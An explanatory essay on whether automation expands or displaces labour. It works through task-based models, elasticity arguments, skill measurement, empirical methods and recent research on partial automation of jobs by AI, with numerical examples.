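# Does automation expand or displace human labour? The evidence on tasks, productivity and skill bias

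## What it means for automation to expand or displace labour

Automation is the transfer of a task from human labour to machines or software. Power looms took over weaving in the early nineteenth century, tractors took over ploughing, and software now reads invoices and drafts letters. Economists have disagreed for about two hundred years over whether such transfers increase or reduce employers' demand for human work. They disagree partly about facts, but a good deal of the disagreement comes from answering different questions: whether total demand for labour rises or falls, which workers gain or lose, and how much an hour of work produces. One machine can move these outcomes in different directions, so evidence on one is of limited use for judging the others.

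A task is a single activity needed to produce something. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) give the example of making a shirt, which requires design, yarn production, weaving and dyeing, as well as accounting, marketing and transport. Either people or capital (here, machines and software) can do each task. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer gives to one person. Much of the difficulty in interpreting the evidence arises because machines take over tasks, while people keep or lose jobs.

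### One office, several answers

An imaginary office processes invoices for other companies. It employs ten clerks for 40 hours a week at $20 an hour, and each clerk processes ten invoices an hour. The office then buys software that reads the supplier, date and amount off each invoice. The clerks no longer type these in and only do the remaining work, so each now processes twenty invoices an hour. Output per hour doubles in every version of the example that follows.

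Suppose first that the number of invoices stays the same and the work left over is hard, involving disputed amounts, missing orders and angry suppliers. The office keeps its five best clerks and raises their pay to $24. Its weekly spending on wages falls from $8,000 to $4,800, although the remaining clerks each earn more than before. Now suppose the office cuts its prices, wins three times as many invoices, and finds that the leftover work is easy. It employs fifteen clerks at $17. Spending on wages rises to $10,200, but the original ten clerks have all taken a pay cut. Whether the software was "good for labour" therefore depends on the case, and on whether we measure total wages or the pay of the clerks who stayed.

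The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002) examines two departments of a large American bank, which it calls Cabot Bank, after the bank introduced software in the 1990s that reads the amounts on cheques. In the deposit department, the number of workers per million cheques fell from 67 to 53. Managers there split the job of proof machine operator, who had prepared, keyed and balanced the cheques, into several narrower ones. Workers who removed staples and turned the cheques the right way up earned $9.51 an hour, about 5 percent less than the operators had. Those who tracked down errors on screen earned $11, about 10 percent more than the operators had, and the fastest keyers made $13.50. In the upstairs department, which handled overdrafts and stopped payments, managers merged narrow jobs into broader ones. Staff there fell from 650 to 470, and the bank moved most of the remaining workers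 up a pay grade. About two-thirds of the productivity gain upstairs came from the reorganisation and a third from the technology, so the technology alone did not determine the outcome.

Cabot's deposit department laid nobody off, because the volume of cheques was growing fast. But that growth came largely from Cabot buying other banks. Clerks at those banks had previously processed the cheques, and the records of one growing firm cannot show what happened to those clerks.

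### The demand for labour

Labour demand is the amount of work employers want at given wages. Economists often track it by the wage bill, which is wages times employment. A head count by itself can mislead, since weaker demand may show up as lower pay rather than fewer jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo work from a simple identity:

wage bill = value added × labour share

Value added is the value of what a firm or an economy produces, minus the materials and services it buys in. The labour share is the part of value added that goes to workers. The average wage therefore equals output per worker, measured as value added, times the labour share. If output per worker rises from $100,000 to $110,000 while the labour share falls from 60 to 50 percent, the average wage falls from $60,000 to $55,000. *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 1)*, a set of lecture slides by Autor (2026), derives formally that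 automation can lower wages even as output per worker rises.

Higher productivity need not raise pay. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) explains that employers hire according to the marginal product of labour, meaning what one more worker would add, rather than the average product. The marginal and average products usually move together, but they don't have to. In an office of ten clerks where software reads nearly everything, output per clerk is very high, but an eleventh clerk may add almost nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore set a displacement effect (machines take over tasks) against a productivity effect (cheaper production raises the need for the tasks people still do) and a reinstatement effect (new tasks appear for people).

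In the early nineteenth century this debate was called the machinery question, and the economist David Ricardo took both sides of it. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later, in the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he withdrew that view and gave a worked example. A capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages sets half the workers to building a machine. The next year profit is still £2,000, but so much capital is tied up in the machine that only £5,500 remains for wages. Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), replied that machinery could lower general wages only when building it draws workers away from making the goods that labourers consume, which was Ricardo's case, or when the machine itself uses up more of those goods than it produces. By the figures that Acemoglu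 and Johnson collect, the number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, but their weekly pay fell from 240 to 99 old pence, so their total wages fell by almost half. The power loom was probably not the whole cause, since factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820 and the handloom trade was easy to enter. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, accept that the weavers suffered but find that machinery never caused mass unemployment. Both can be true, because machinery can harm workers in one trade without reducing the total demand for labour.

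Ricardo's chapter also illustrates the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose machinery lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people buy only twice as many. Half the stocking makers must then find other work. If output per worker rises by a factor *a*, the price falls in proportion, and the elasticity of demand is a constant ε, then purchases grow by a factor of *a*^ε and employment in the trade changes by a factor of *a*^(ε − 1). In Ricardo's example ε is 0.5, so employment changes by a factor of 4^(−0.5), or one half. Employment rises when the elasticity is above one and falls when it is below one. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) uses this mechanism to explain why productivity growth in manufacturing went with rising employment for a long time and with falling employment later. The formula covers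 only one industry, so it leaves out the labour needed to make whatever else customers buy with the money they save on stockings.

The elasticity of substitution, a separate concept despite its similar name, measures how readily one input can replace another as their relative costs change. For machines and workers, it is the percentage by which the ratio of machines to workers rises when labour becomes one percent more expensive relative to machines. If it is below one, firms switch too little to machines to offset a rise in relative wages, so labour's share of costs rises. If it is above one, they switch enough that labour's share falls. Economists also apply the measure to two kinds of worker, such as graduates and non-graduates, where it determines how much a larger supply of graduates reduces their pay advantage.

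### Output per hour

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. It can rise because the same people produce more or because fewer people produce the same amount, and the ratio is the same either way. The two invented offices, one with five clerks and one with fifteen, have the same labour productivity.

Labour productivity, or output per hour, can also rise because a firm has bought more equipment. Total factor productivity excludes this effect by comparing output with labour and capital combined. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook, growth in labour productivity is roughly the sum of three terms: growth in total factor productivity, growth in capital per hour weighted by capital's share of costs, and an adjustment for the make-up of the workforce weighted by labour's share. If output per hour grows by 3 percent, capital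 per hour grows by 6 percent, and capital's share is one third, then capital accounts for 2 points of the growth. With an unchanged workforce, the remaining 1 point is total factor productivity. The workforce adjustment is needed because dismissing the least experienced staff raises output per hour without making anyone better at their work.

That remaining point is what the measured inputs don't explain. It includes the effects of better management and economies of scale as well as new technology, and it doesn't show how the gain was divided between wages and profits.

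### What "skill" refers to

Researchers usually describe who gains from automation in terms of skill, but they use the word carelessly. Autor's slides define skill as a worker's capability at performing various tasks. No survey records that directly, so researchers have used at least three different proxies.

The oldest measure of skill is schooling. Studies of the college premium, the gap in average wages between college graduates and workers who stopped at high school, count a degree as skill. So does most writing on skill-biased technological change, the idea that new technology raises the productivity of skilled workers relative to others. Other researchers rank occupations by pay and call the bottom, middle and top low-, middle- and high-skilled. In studies of generative AI, skill often means experience or past performance within a single occupation. *What is really happening to jobs?*,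 from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), uses this sense when it reports that AI tools have often helped less experienced and poorer performers most. But experience and performance are different things, since a newcomer may be more able than a veteran.

A clerk who left school at eighteen and has processed invoices for thirty years is low-skilled by schooling, perhaps middling by wage rank, and highly skilled by experience. A first-year lawyer is highly skilled by schooling but has little experience. Software that helps novices can therefore narrow the gap between junior and senior lawyers while widening the gap between lawyers and clerks. A finding that AI "helps the less skilled" contradicts a finding that computers favoured the skilled only if both measure skill the same way.

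Gains can also be relative or absolute. *Tasks at Work* (2026) points out that in the older standard models, technology that favours skilled workers always raises the real wages of low-skilled workers too, even as it increases inequality. This is because those models treat technology as making people better at what they already do. When a machine takes over workers' tasks instead, their real wages do not necessarily rise.

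### How researchers look for an answer

The randomised trial is the cleanest design. For example, an employer with 200 invoice clerks gives the software to 100 of them, chosen at random, and compares how long the two groups take. Random choice should spread keenness and talent about evenly between the groups, so a gap too large to be luck is the effect of the software. These trials usually measure the effect on a single task, and sometimes on a worker's whole output, over weeks or months. If reading invoices takes a quarter of a clerk's day and the software halves that time, it saves 50 percent of the time spent reading but only 12.5 percent of the day. Such a trial also holds the number of clerks fixed, so it cannot show whether the employer will want fewer of them next year.

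When workers are not randomly assigned to use a tool, researchers often use a difference-in-differences comparison. For example, one branch of a firm gets new software and another does not. Clerks at the first branch go from 10 to 15 invoices an hour, while clerks at the second go from 10 to 12, perhaps because suppliers have started to send tidier invoices. The estimated effect of the software is the difference between the two changes, 5 minus 2, or 3 invoices an hour. Researchers can use this method to follow workers, firms or whole occupations over years, and to study tools that reach different teams at different dates. SIEPR classifies a well-known study of an AI assistant in a call centre as difference-in-differences rather than a randomised trial because the company introduced the assistant in stages.

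The comparison assumes that without the software both groups would have changed by the same amount. That is easy to doubt when the groups are occupations. The US central bank began to raise interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out in November, and SIEPR cites two papers in which hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall between those dates. A comparison that starts in 2022 may therefore reflect the rise in interest rates. Comparisons between firms can also mislead when the firms compete. If an adopting firm takes customers from a rival and hires three people, and the rival lets three go, the comparison shows a gap of six jobs even though total employment has not changed.

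An AI exposure score measures the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up, or that workers already use AI for. Researchers sort occupations by this score and compare their outcomes. SIEPR, for example, found that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. The score alone doesn't establish whether AI caused such changes, although people cite it as if it did.

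An exposure score of this kind does not show whether employment or pay will rise or fall. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson compare two highly exposed occupations whose routine work was well suited to computers. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 to 1.11 million, while their real hourly pay rose from about $13 to $18. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40. On their account, computers took over the easier part of the accounting clerks' work and the harder part of the inventory clerks' work.

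The economy as a whole has no comparison group. Statisticians can measure the national wage bill, the labour share and output per hour, but they need a model to estimate what these would have been without automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo, for example, infer how much automation displaced American workers from the changes in each industry's labour share that changing wages and capital costs cannot explain. Their estimate depends on the assumption that automation and new tasks caused these unexplained changes.

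## The task model: how automation can raise or lower the demand for labour

Estimating what national wages would have been without automation requires a model in which machines can take work away from people. Older textbook models leave this out because every new technology in them makes labour or capital more productive at its existing work. Acemoglu and Restrepo object that robots instead enlarge the set of tasks that capital can perform, so they build their model around tasks. Autor's lecture slides contain a simplified version that is easy to work through by hand, in which every task takes the same share of spending.

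### A line of tasks

The model places all the tasks in an economy along a line of length one, running from N − 1 to N. The further right a task lies, the better people are at it relative to machines. Machines can do any task to the left of a threshold, I, but only people can do the rest. If N is 1 and I is 0.40, machines do the left-hand 40 percent of tasks and people do the other 60 percent. Automation raises I. New tasks for people raise N, which adds tasks at the right-hand end and, because the line always has length one, retires the oldest ones at the left.

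Acemoglu and Restrepo call labour's part of the line the labour task content of production. In Autor's version it is simply N − I, and it equals the labour share of value added. If we write *s* for N − I, output is

Y = Θ × (K / (1 − *s*))^(1 − *s*) × (L / *s*)^*s*

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and Θ reflects how productive each is at its own tasks. The textbook formula has the same shape but fixed exponents. Here automation changes the exponents themselves, giving machines more weight in production and people less. The wage-bill identity then gives a wage of W = *s* × Y / L.

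In Acemoglu and Restrepo's full version, firms can use more of one task and less of another as task prices change. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures how readily they do so. The labour share then depends on wages and machine costs as well as on the task content, but a rise in I still lowers it and a rise in N raises it, whatever the value of σ. Autor's version is the case where σ equals one and the price terms drop out.

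### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

Now let machines take over one more sliver of the line, of width dI. In Autor's version the wage changes by

d ln W = −dI / (N − I) + [ln(W / γ_L) − ln(R / γ_M)] × dI

R is the rental rate, the cost of using a machine for a given time. γ_L and γ_M are the amounts of the task that one worker and one machine complete in that time. A unit of the task therefore costs W / γ_L when a person does it and R / γ_M when a machine does it. A clerk who earns $20 an hour and reads ten invoices an hour costs $2 an invoice. Software that costs $16 an hour and reads at the same rate costs $1.60 an invoice.

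The negative term is the displacement effect. The same number of workers must now share a smaller set of tasks, where one more worker adds less than before. The bracketed term is the productivity effect. It is positive because firms automate only where the machine is cheaper, and the saving raises output, which increases demand for the tasks that people still do. The productivity effect is not necessarily larger than the displacement effect. The labour share falls either way, so wages grow by less than output per worker.

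When N rises instead, a positive reinstatement term, dN / (N − I), replaces the displacement term because workers can spread out over more tasks. Output also rises, so new tasks always raise labour demand in this model. Autor gets that result by assuming that people do the new tasks more cheaply than machines did the old tasks that disappear. The labour share holds steady only if new tasks appear as fast as machines take over existing ones.

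A technology that makes workers or machines better at their existing tasks moves neither I nor N, so it displaces nobody. In Autor's version, it raises wages in step with output. In the full version, it also shifts spending between labour and capital, and Acemoglu and Restrepo find that labour demand could fall in one case. If workers become more productive but σ is below one minus the labour share, employers need so little extra output from them that the wage bill shrinks. With a labour share of 60 percent, σ would have to be below 0.4. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8 for American industries, so they consider this unlikely. In their model, improving machines at tasks they already do always raises labour demand.

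### How large a saving is enough?

Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 60, with the number of workers and the stock of machines fixed. A new technology automates another 6 percent of all tasks, so I rises from 0.40 to 0.46 and the labour share falls from 60 to 54 percent. For the wage bill to stay at 60, output must rise by about 11 percent, to 60 / 0.54, or about 111.

Suppose machines do the newly automated tasks 20 percent more cheaply than people did. Saving 20 percent on 6 percent of costs cuts total costs by roughly 1.2 percent, so output cannot rise by anything like 11 percent. For the exact formula, labour used to cost 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, times as much as the machines in these tasks, so output is multiplied by 1.25^0.06, a rise of about 1.3 percent. The wage bill falls from 60 to 54.7, while the income of the machines' owners rises from 40 to 46.6. In the model, the whole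 workforce stays employed and pay adjusts, so workers earn almost 9 percent less.

At break-even, the cost ratio raised to the power 0.06 equals 1 / 0.9, so labour must have cost 5.8 times as much as the machines.

| Cost saving on the automated tasks | Labour cost as a multiple of machine cost | Change in output | Change in wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | +0.3% | −9.7% |
| 20% | 1.25 | +1.3% | −8.8% |
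| 50% | 2 | +4.2% | −6.2% |
| 83% | 5.8 | +11.1% | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | +14.8% | +3.3% |

These savings are averages over the automated tasks. With a fixed stock of machines, firms bid up the rental rate as they automate more tasks, and in this example the wage falls by about 22 percent relative to that rate. Automating the first tasks therefore saves more than the average, and automating the last ones saves less.

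The displacement loss is about a tenth of the wage bill in every row, with little variation, because it depends only on how many tasks people lose. The gain depends on how much better the machines are. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore argue that brilliant machines threaten labour less than "so-so technologies", which are just cheap enough for firms to adopt. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human agents but is generally regarded by customers as poor. If a clerk costs $2 per invoice, software that reads one for ten cents easily clears the break-even ratio. At $1.90 the software is still worth buying, but workers lose nearly the full tenth of the wage bill.

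The size of the saving also depends on wages. A machine that does an hour's work for $16 saves 20 percent where workers earn $20 an hour and 60 percent where they earn $40. For this reason, Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest, automation may have helped workers more in countries with ageing workforces and scarce production labour, such as Germany and Japan, than in the United States.

The cost saving needed to keep wages from falling also grows as automation proceeds. For the next small set of tasks, labour must cost *e*^(1/*s*) times as much as the machine, where *s* is the labour share. That ratio is 5.3 when the labour share is 60 percent, 6.4 at 54 percent and 28 at 30 percent. It rises because each further task lost is a larger proportion of the tasks people have left.

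New tasks can undo the loss. If the same economy also gains new work for people equal to 6 percent of the line, N rises from 1 to 1.06 and labour's share returns to 60 percent. The wage bill then ends 1.3 percent above where it started, plus whatever the new tasks add to output, whereas automation alone would have cut it by 8.8 percent. Automation's effect on wages over decades thus depends heavily on how quickly new tasks appear. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for the United States since 1947 are largely an attempt to measure the rates of automation and new task creation separately.

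### More capital, and better machines in old tasks

The example looks bad for workers largely because the stock of machines is fixed. Firms that automate want more machines, and over some years manufacturers can build them. Suppose they can supply any number at an unchanged rental rate. Competition then passes the whole cost saving to labour, the only thing still in fixed supply. A 20 percent saving, measured at the original wage, is worth 1.3 percent of all costs. Spread over the 54 percent of costs that still consist of wages, it raises pay by about 2.5 percent. Even a 5 percent saving raises pay by 0.6 percent, whereas the same technology lowered pay when the stock of machines was fixed.

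This outcome requires the capital stock to grow by 31 percent and output by 14 percent. Most of the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises from 40 to 52, while wages rise from 60 to 61.5. The labour share therefore still falls, to 54 percent. How soon an economy can get there is an empirical question, and Autor describes the growth of capital as a medium-run process. Some studies assume that this growth has already happened. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), for example, firms in a small country rent capital at a world rate they cannot affect.

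Improvements to machines in tasks they already perform also help workers. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, gives the examples of a factory that replaces its steam engine with an electric motor and a firm that buys faster cranes. If machines become 25 percent more productive in 6 percent of tasks that were automated long ago, output rises by 1.3 percent, the same as when machines newly took over that many tasks at a 20 percent saving. But no worker loses a task, so the wage bill also rises by 1.3 percent. If the improvement covers all 40 percent of the tasks that machines do, output and the wage bill both rise by 9.3 percent, even with a fixed number of machines.

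The same invention can both raise and lower the demand for labour. Suppose machines already do 40 percent of all tasks. A new generation is 25 percent more productive in those tasks and takes over another 6 percent of all tasks from workers, at a 20 percent saving. The wage bill then falls by only 0.3 percent. The effect on pay therefore depends on how much better the new machines do the tasks that were already automated, as well as on how many tasks they take from workers.

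However, firms may also move better machines into new tasks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), growing stocks of data make capital more productive, and as it improves, firms also use it for tasks that people did. If tasks are sufficiently complementary, meaning that more of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another, the productivity gain and the displacement cancel exactly in the long run and wages stagnate. If firms can substitute between tasks readily enough, automation stops before reaching a limit and wages keep rising with productivity.

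### Customers' demand in a single industry

Within one industry, the outcome also depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. If the elasticity of demand, ε, is constant, raising productivity by a factor *a* multiplies employment by *a*^(ε − 1), as in Ricardo's stocking example. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives this rule by assuming that competition drives the price down to the labour cost per unit, which is the wage divided by the number of units each worker makes.

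If productivity rises by 25 percent and the price falls by 20 percent as a result, the effect on employment depends on the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 12 percent more and employment falls by 11 percent. At an elasticity of 1, they buy 25 percent more and employment does not change. At an elasticity of 2, they buy 56 percent more and employment rises by 25 percent.

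This works only if the price falls in step with productivity, and often it won't. If wages make up only 40 percent of an industry's costs and its other costs per unit stay the same, the price falls by 8 percent rather than 20. Employment then falls by about 5.5 percent even at an elasticity of 2, and the elasticity has to reach about 2.7 for the industry to keep all its workers. A firm with few competitors may also keep part of the saving as profit.

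Bessen's formula describes technology that makes workers more productive; he sets aside the cases in which machines replace them completely. Restrepo's equivalent includes the tasks that workers lose:

change in employment = (ε − λ) × gain in total factor productivity − displacement

Here λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the same quantity as σ in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, and the changes are in logarithms. In a hypothetical industry, labour's share of tasks falls from 60 to 54 percent, and automation cuts the cost of the affected tasks by 20 percent. If λ equals one and wages and machine costs stay constant, total factor productivity rises by 1.3 percent and displacement is about 10.5 percent. The demand elasticity would have to be nearly nine to keep employment from falling. Output per worker rises by almost 13 percent, but the price falls by just over 1 percent because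 firms must pay for the machines. An elasticity above one is therefore enough to maintain employment only when nearly all the gain in output per worker reaches customers through lower prices.

The elasticity also changes as the price falls. Bessen supposes that people have many uses for a product and buy it for every use worth more than the price. If the uses of cloth are spread evenly in value from $0 to $10 a yard, the elasticity is the price divided by the gap between the price and $10. It is 4 at a price of $8, 1 at $5 and 0.25 at $2. A long series of price cuts therefore adds jobs at first and later removes them, which is how Bessen accounts for the rise and fall of employment in American textiles, steel and cars.

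Economists dispute how far this applies to the whole economy. Restrepo thinks the emphasis on demand elasticities is misplaced at that level, because they mostly determine how sales move between firms and industries. Customers who save money on cloth spend it elsewhere, and the effect on wages depends on which industries receive it. If $1 million in sales moves from an industry with a labour share of 30 percent to one with a share of 60 percent, the wage bill rises by $300,000, and the opposite move lowers it by the same amount. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the composition effect. Bessen's argument does not contradict Restrepo's, because it covers only the industry that adopts the technology.

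### What the hopeful and the gloomy conclusions assume

Caselli and Manning (2017) make the strongest general case for optimism in *Robot Arithmetic*. They prove that better technology of any kind raises the average real wage under four main conditions: doubling all inputs doubles output, markets are competitive, the interest rate stays constant, and investment goods such as machines do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. They cite data showing that investment goods have become cheaper. The result holds however many tasks machines take over. If machines get relatively cheaper, the owners of existing machines earn less from them, and any additional machine earns only what it adds to output, so the rest of the gain must go to labour.

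If the theorem's conditions do not hold, the gain could go to others instead of workers. If robots require a rare mineral, its owners may capture the gain. If new technology weakens competition, firms may keep it as higher profit margins. If the interest rate rises, more of it goes to whoever finances the machines. Caselli and Manning compare an economy before and after it has fully adjusted, so their theorem does not cover the years in between. The calculation with a fixed stock of machines applies to those years, so the two results are compatible.

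The average wage can rise while some workers' wages fall. Restrepo finds that when capital is plentiful, a group's real wage can fall only if its members cannot easily move to other tasks and automation reduces costs only slightly. If displaced clerks could take up other work for a small cut in pay, all wages would rise together. A large enough cost saving outweighs the displacement even for workers who cannot move. Automation can therefore lower wages in general only if capital is scarce, savings are small and few new tasks appear, but it can harm particular workers even when capital is abundant. Caselli and Manning also consider robots that can do everything a person can. Labour is then no longer scarce, and wages fall to zero. If competition is perfect, all prices also fall to zero, though Caselli and Manning note that their method cannot describe how an economy would reach that state.

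In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) use national data to estimate which side of the break-even point rich countries are on. They show that, under competition and constant returns, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per hour of work. When capital is abundant, giving more tasks to machines raises pay. They estimate that labour's share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve countries they study, and that its decline contributed about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They add that a fall in labour's share caused by firms gaining market power would lower wages directly.

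Their estimate is less secure than the theorem behind it. Their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, with capital measured in dollars or euros. Measuring American capital in thousands of dollars instead would turn that logarithm from positive to negative and reverse the sign of the main term, even though nothing in the economy had changed. The version in Autor's slides avoids this problem because it also includes the productivity of machines relative to workers in each task. The break-even calculation depends on that ratio, which national statistics don't include.

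## When only part of a job is automated

The break-even ratio compares a machine with a worker on a single task, but a machine usually takes over only some of the tasks in a job. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said at a company event on financial services that if 90 percent of a job is automated, everyone does the other 10 percent. Gans illustrates the idea in *The Last Ten Per Cent* with a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents. She has more time for clients and strategy, her service gets better and cheaper, and clients may buy more of it. But she may instead have lost most of her work, and firms may need fewer lawyers.

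Suppose software does nine-tenths of a lawyer's work at no cost, so that she handles ten times as many cases and the fee per case falls by 90 percent. By the rule for a single industry, all the lawyers keep their jobs only if the elasticity of demand is at least one. If it is 0.5, clients bring about 3.2 times as many cases, which about a third of the lawyers can handle. This calculation assumes that the remaining tenth of the job stays the same and lawyers just do it more often.

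Adding up exposed tasks requires a similar assumption, that automating one task leaves the value of the others unchanged. The best-known example, which Imas discusses in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, is a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and estimated that about 19 percent of American workers could see half or more of their tasks affected. They did not claim that those workers would lose half their jobs.

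### Tasks that multiply

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others, so one badly done task lowers the value of all the rest. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer named this kind of production after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose a lawyer's job consists of reviewing documents and advising clients. The quality of each task equals the share of her day she gives it, and her output is the two qualities multiplied together. She splits the day evenly, so her output is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Her firm then rents a machine that reviews documents at a quality of 0.3. She spends the whole day advising, at a quality of 1, and output rises to 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. The machine is worse at reviewing than she was, but it frees her to advise clients twice as well. Gans and Goldfarb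 call this the focus mechanism.

Imas sets out the general case. A worker with *h* hours and productivity *a* divides the time equally among *n* tasks, so output is (*ah*/*n*)^*n*. If machines of quality θ take over *k* of the tasks, output becomes

θ^*k* × (*ah* / (*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

Output rises if θ exceeds the worker's old quality, *ah*/*n*, multiplied by (1 − *k*/*n*)^((*n* − *k*)/*k*). In a job of ten tasks, a machine that takes over one task needs to be only 39 percent as good as the worker was, while machines that take over nine must be 77 percent as good. If those nine machines match the worker's old quality, output rises tenfold, which is Amodei's case at its best. If they are half as good, output falls by 98 percent, because halving the quality of nine tasks divides output by 512 and the improvement in the last task multiplies it by only ten.

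The focus mechanism also depends on how much extra time improves the remaining work. If quality rose only with the square root of time, the lawyer's reviewing machine would have to be 71 percent as good as she was, rather than 50 percent. Extra time can't improve the work of a clerk who already enters every figure correctly, so the only possible gain is processing more invoices.

### Who gets the gain

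In the two-task example, the machine adds 0.05 to output. If the price of legal work stays the same, the lawyer and her firm together gain only if the machine's rent is below 0.05. The price stays roughly the same for a firm that adopts the machine before its rivals cut their prices.

Once every firm has the machine, competition lowers the price. If firms make no profit and pay only for lawyers and machines, the total wage bill is what clients spend minus the rent on the machines. If the elasticity of demand is one, clients spend the same as before, so the wage bill falls by the rent. If it is below one, clients spend less and the wage bill falls further. The wage bill can rise only if demand is elastic enough for the extra spending to exceed the rent. Employment falls unless clients buy at least 20 percent more legal work, because each lawyer now produces 20 percent more.

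Her pay also depends on how well a machine could do the rest of her job. Suppose the firm could rent a second machine, at the same rent, that advises clients as well as the first reviews documents. Without her, the firm would produce θ² instead of θ, so keeping her is worth θ − θ² plus the rent on the second machine. Excluding that rent, her value to the firm is 0.21 when the machines' quality is 0.3, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9. Better machines therefore first raise the most the firm would pay to keep her, then lower it. Gans likewise warns that wages become harder to predict once the employer has a credible option to automate the whole job.

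### Which tasks the machine takes

The O-ring example assumes that every worker can do every task. Autor and Thompson assume instead that people can do any task up to their own level of expertise but none above it, and that workers must do every task in their occupation that is not automated. If software takes over the hardest task, less expert people can enter the occupation, so employment rises and pay falls. Autor's later lecture slides give ride-hailing as an example of a job that no longer requires expertise but still employs people. If software takes over the easy tasks, workers spend more of their time on the hard ones. Their pay rises, but employment falls relative to occupations that have become easier to enter. The inventory clerks followed the first pattern and the accounting clerks the second.

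Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 American occupations by comparing government task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They scored the expertise of each task by its wording, on the theory that specialists have their own words for things other people rarely discuss. A word scores high if it is uncommon in general reading and appears mostly in one subject. "Elasticity" scores high, but "pernicious" does not, because it appears in many subjects. They then used a language model to match tasks that were the same but worded differently in the two lists, and counted unmatched tasks as either added or removed, such as operating a keypunch, which file clerks no longer do.

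A rise of one standard deviation in the expertise an occupation requires was associated with about 18 percent higher wages. For scale, electricians score about 1.3 standard deviations above proofreaders. A 10 percent increase in the number of tasks was associated with about 3.3 percent higher wages. Employment grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those whose expertise requirements rose. Autor and Thompson conclude that extra tasks increase the demand for an occupation's workers, while higher expertise requirements reduce the number of people who can do the work.

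Typical changes in expertise were much smaller than a standard deviation. Expertise rose fastest in clerical and administrative work, by about 0.03 of a standard deviation per decade, which at the estimated rate would raise wages by about half a percent. The wording measure also misjudges some jobs. For example, it gives executives low scores because their task descriptions are full of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

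Wages might affect which tasks employers remove, rather than the other way round. Autor and Thompson therefore used only the 1977 list to predict how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks. Their predictions also matched the later changes in wages and employment. The evidence that expertise affects pay is stronger than the evidence for why employment fell. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that there may be fewer accounting clerks because fewer were needed to meet demand once they became more productive, not because too few people qualified.

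### Chains of tasks and new job boundaries

Gans and Goldfarb's model also implies that firms may automate several tasks at once, even if machines improve gradually. Take a job with three equal tasks and an original output worth 1, and suppose each machine costs 2.5 to rent. If the machines are 1.5 times as good as the worker was, one machine raises output to about 3.4. That leaves 0.9 after rent, which is less than the original output, so the firm would not rent just one. Two machines raise output to 6.75, which leaves 1.75 after rent. As quality improves, the firm automates nothing until the machines are about 1.41 times as good as the worker was, and then automates two tasks together.

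In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find another reason for sudden changes, the time people spend checking AI output. A data scientist might ask an AI system to fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, and then check only the report. Adding a step to such a chain requires no extra check, but it makes the whole chain more likely to fail and need rerunning.

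Suppose a check takes 20 minutes, and the AI system gets the analysis and report right 80 percent of the time. The data scientist then spends an average of 25 minutes checking, including repeat checks after failures. If the system also fetches the data, and gets that right 90 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 72 percent of the time and checking takes about 28 minutes. Fetching the data by hand takes ten minutes, so automating it as well saves about seven minutes overall. If fetching were the only step given to AI, checking it would take about 22 minutes, and the data scientist would do better to fetch the data by hand. Comparing the person and the AI on fetching alone would therefore wrongly suggest leaving that step to the person even when AI does the rest.

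AI is therefore more useful where the tasks it does well come one after another. Demirer and colleagues compare a lecturer, who can hand over a whole block of research, slides and examples, with a tutor, who does similar things in between exchanges with a student. Using records of what people do with Anthropic's models, they find that the steps done by AI cluster together. Among occupations with the same share of exposed steps, those where the exposed steps are scattered have substantially less of their work done by AI. AI is also more likely to do the same kind of step in occupations where it does the neighbouring ones. However, a language model generated the order of the steps, so the findings depend on how well that order matches the way people work.

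Learning can also link tasks. In *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of the automated tasks to stay good at the rest. Output rises more when the remaining tasks are automated.

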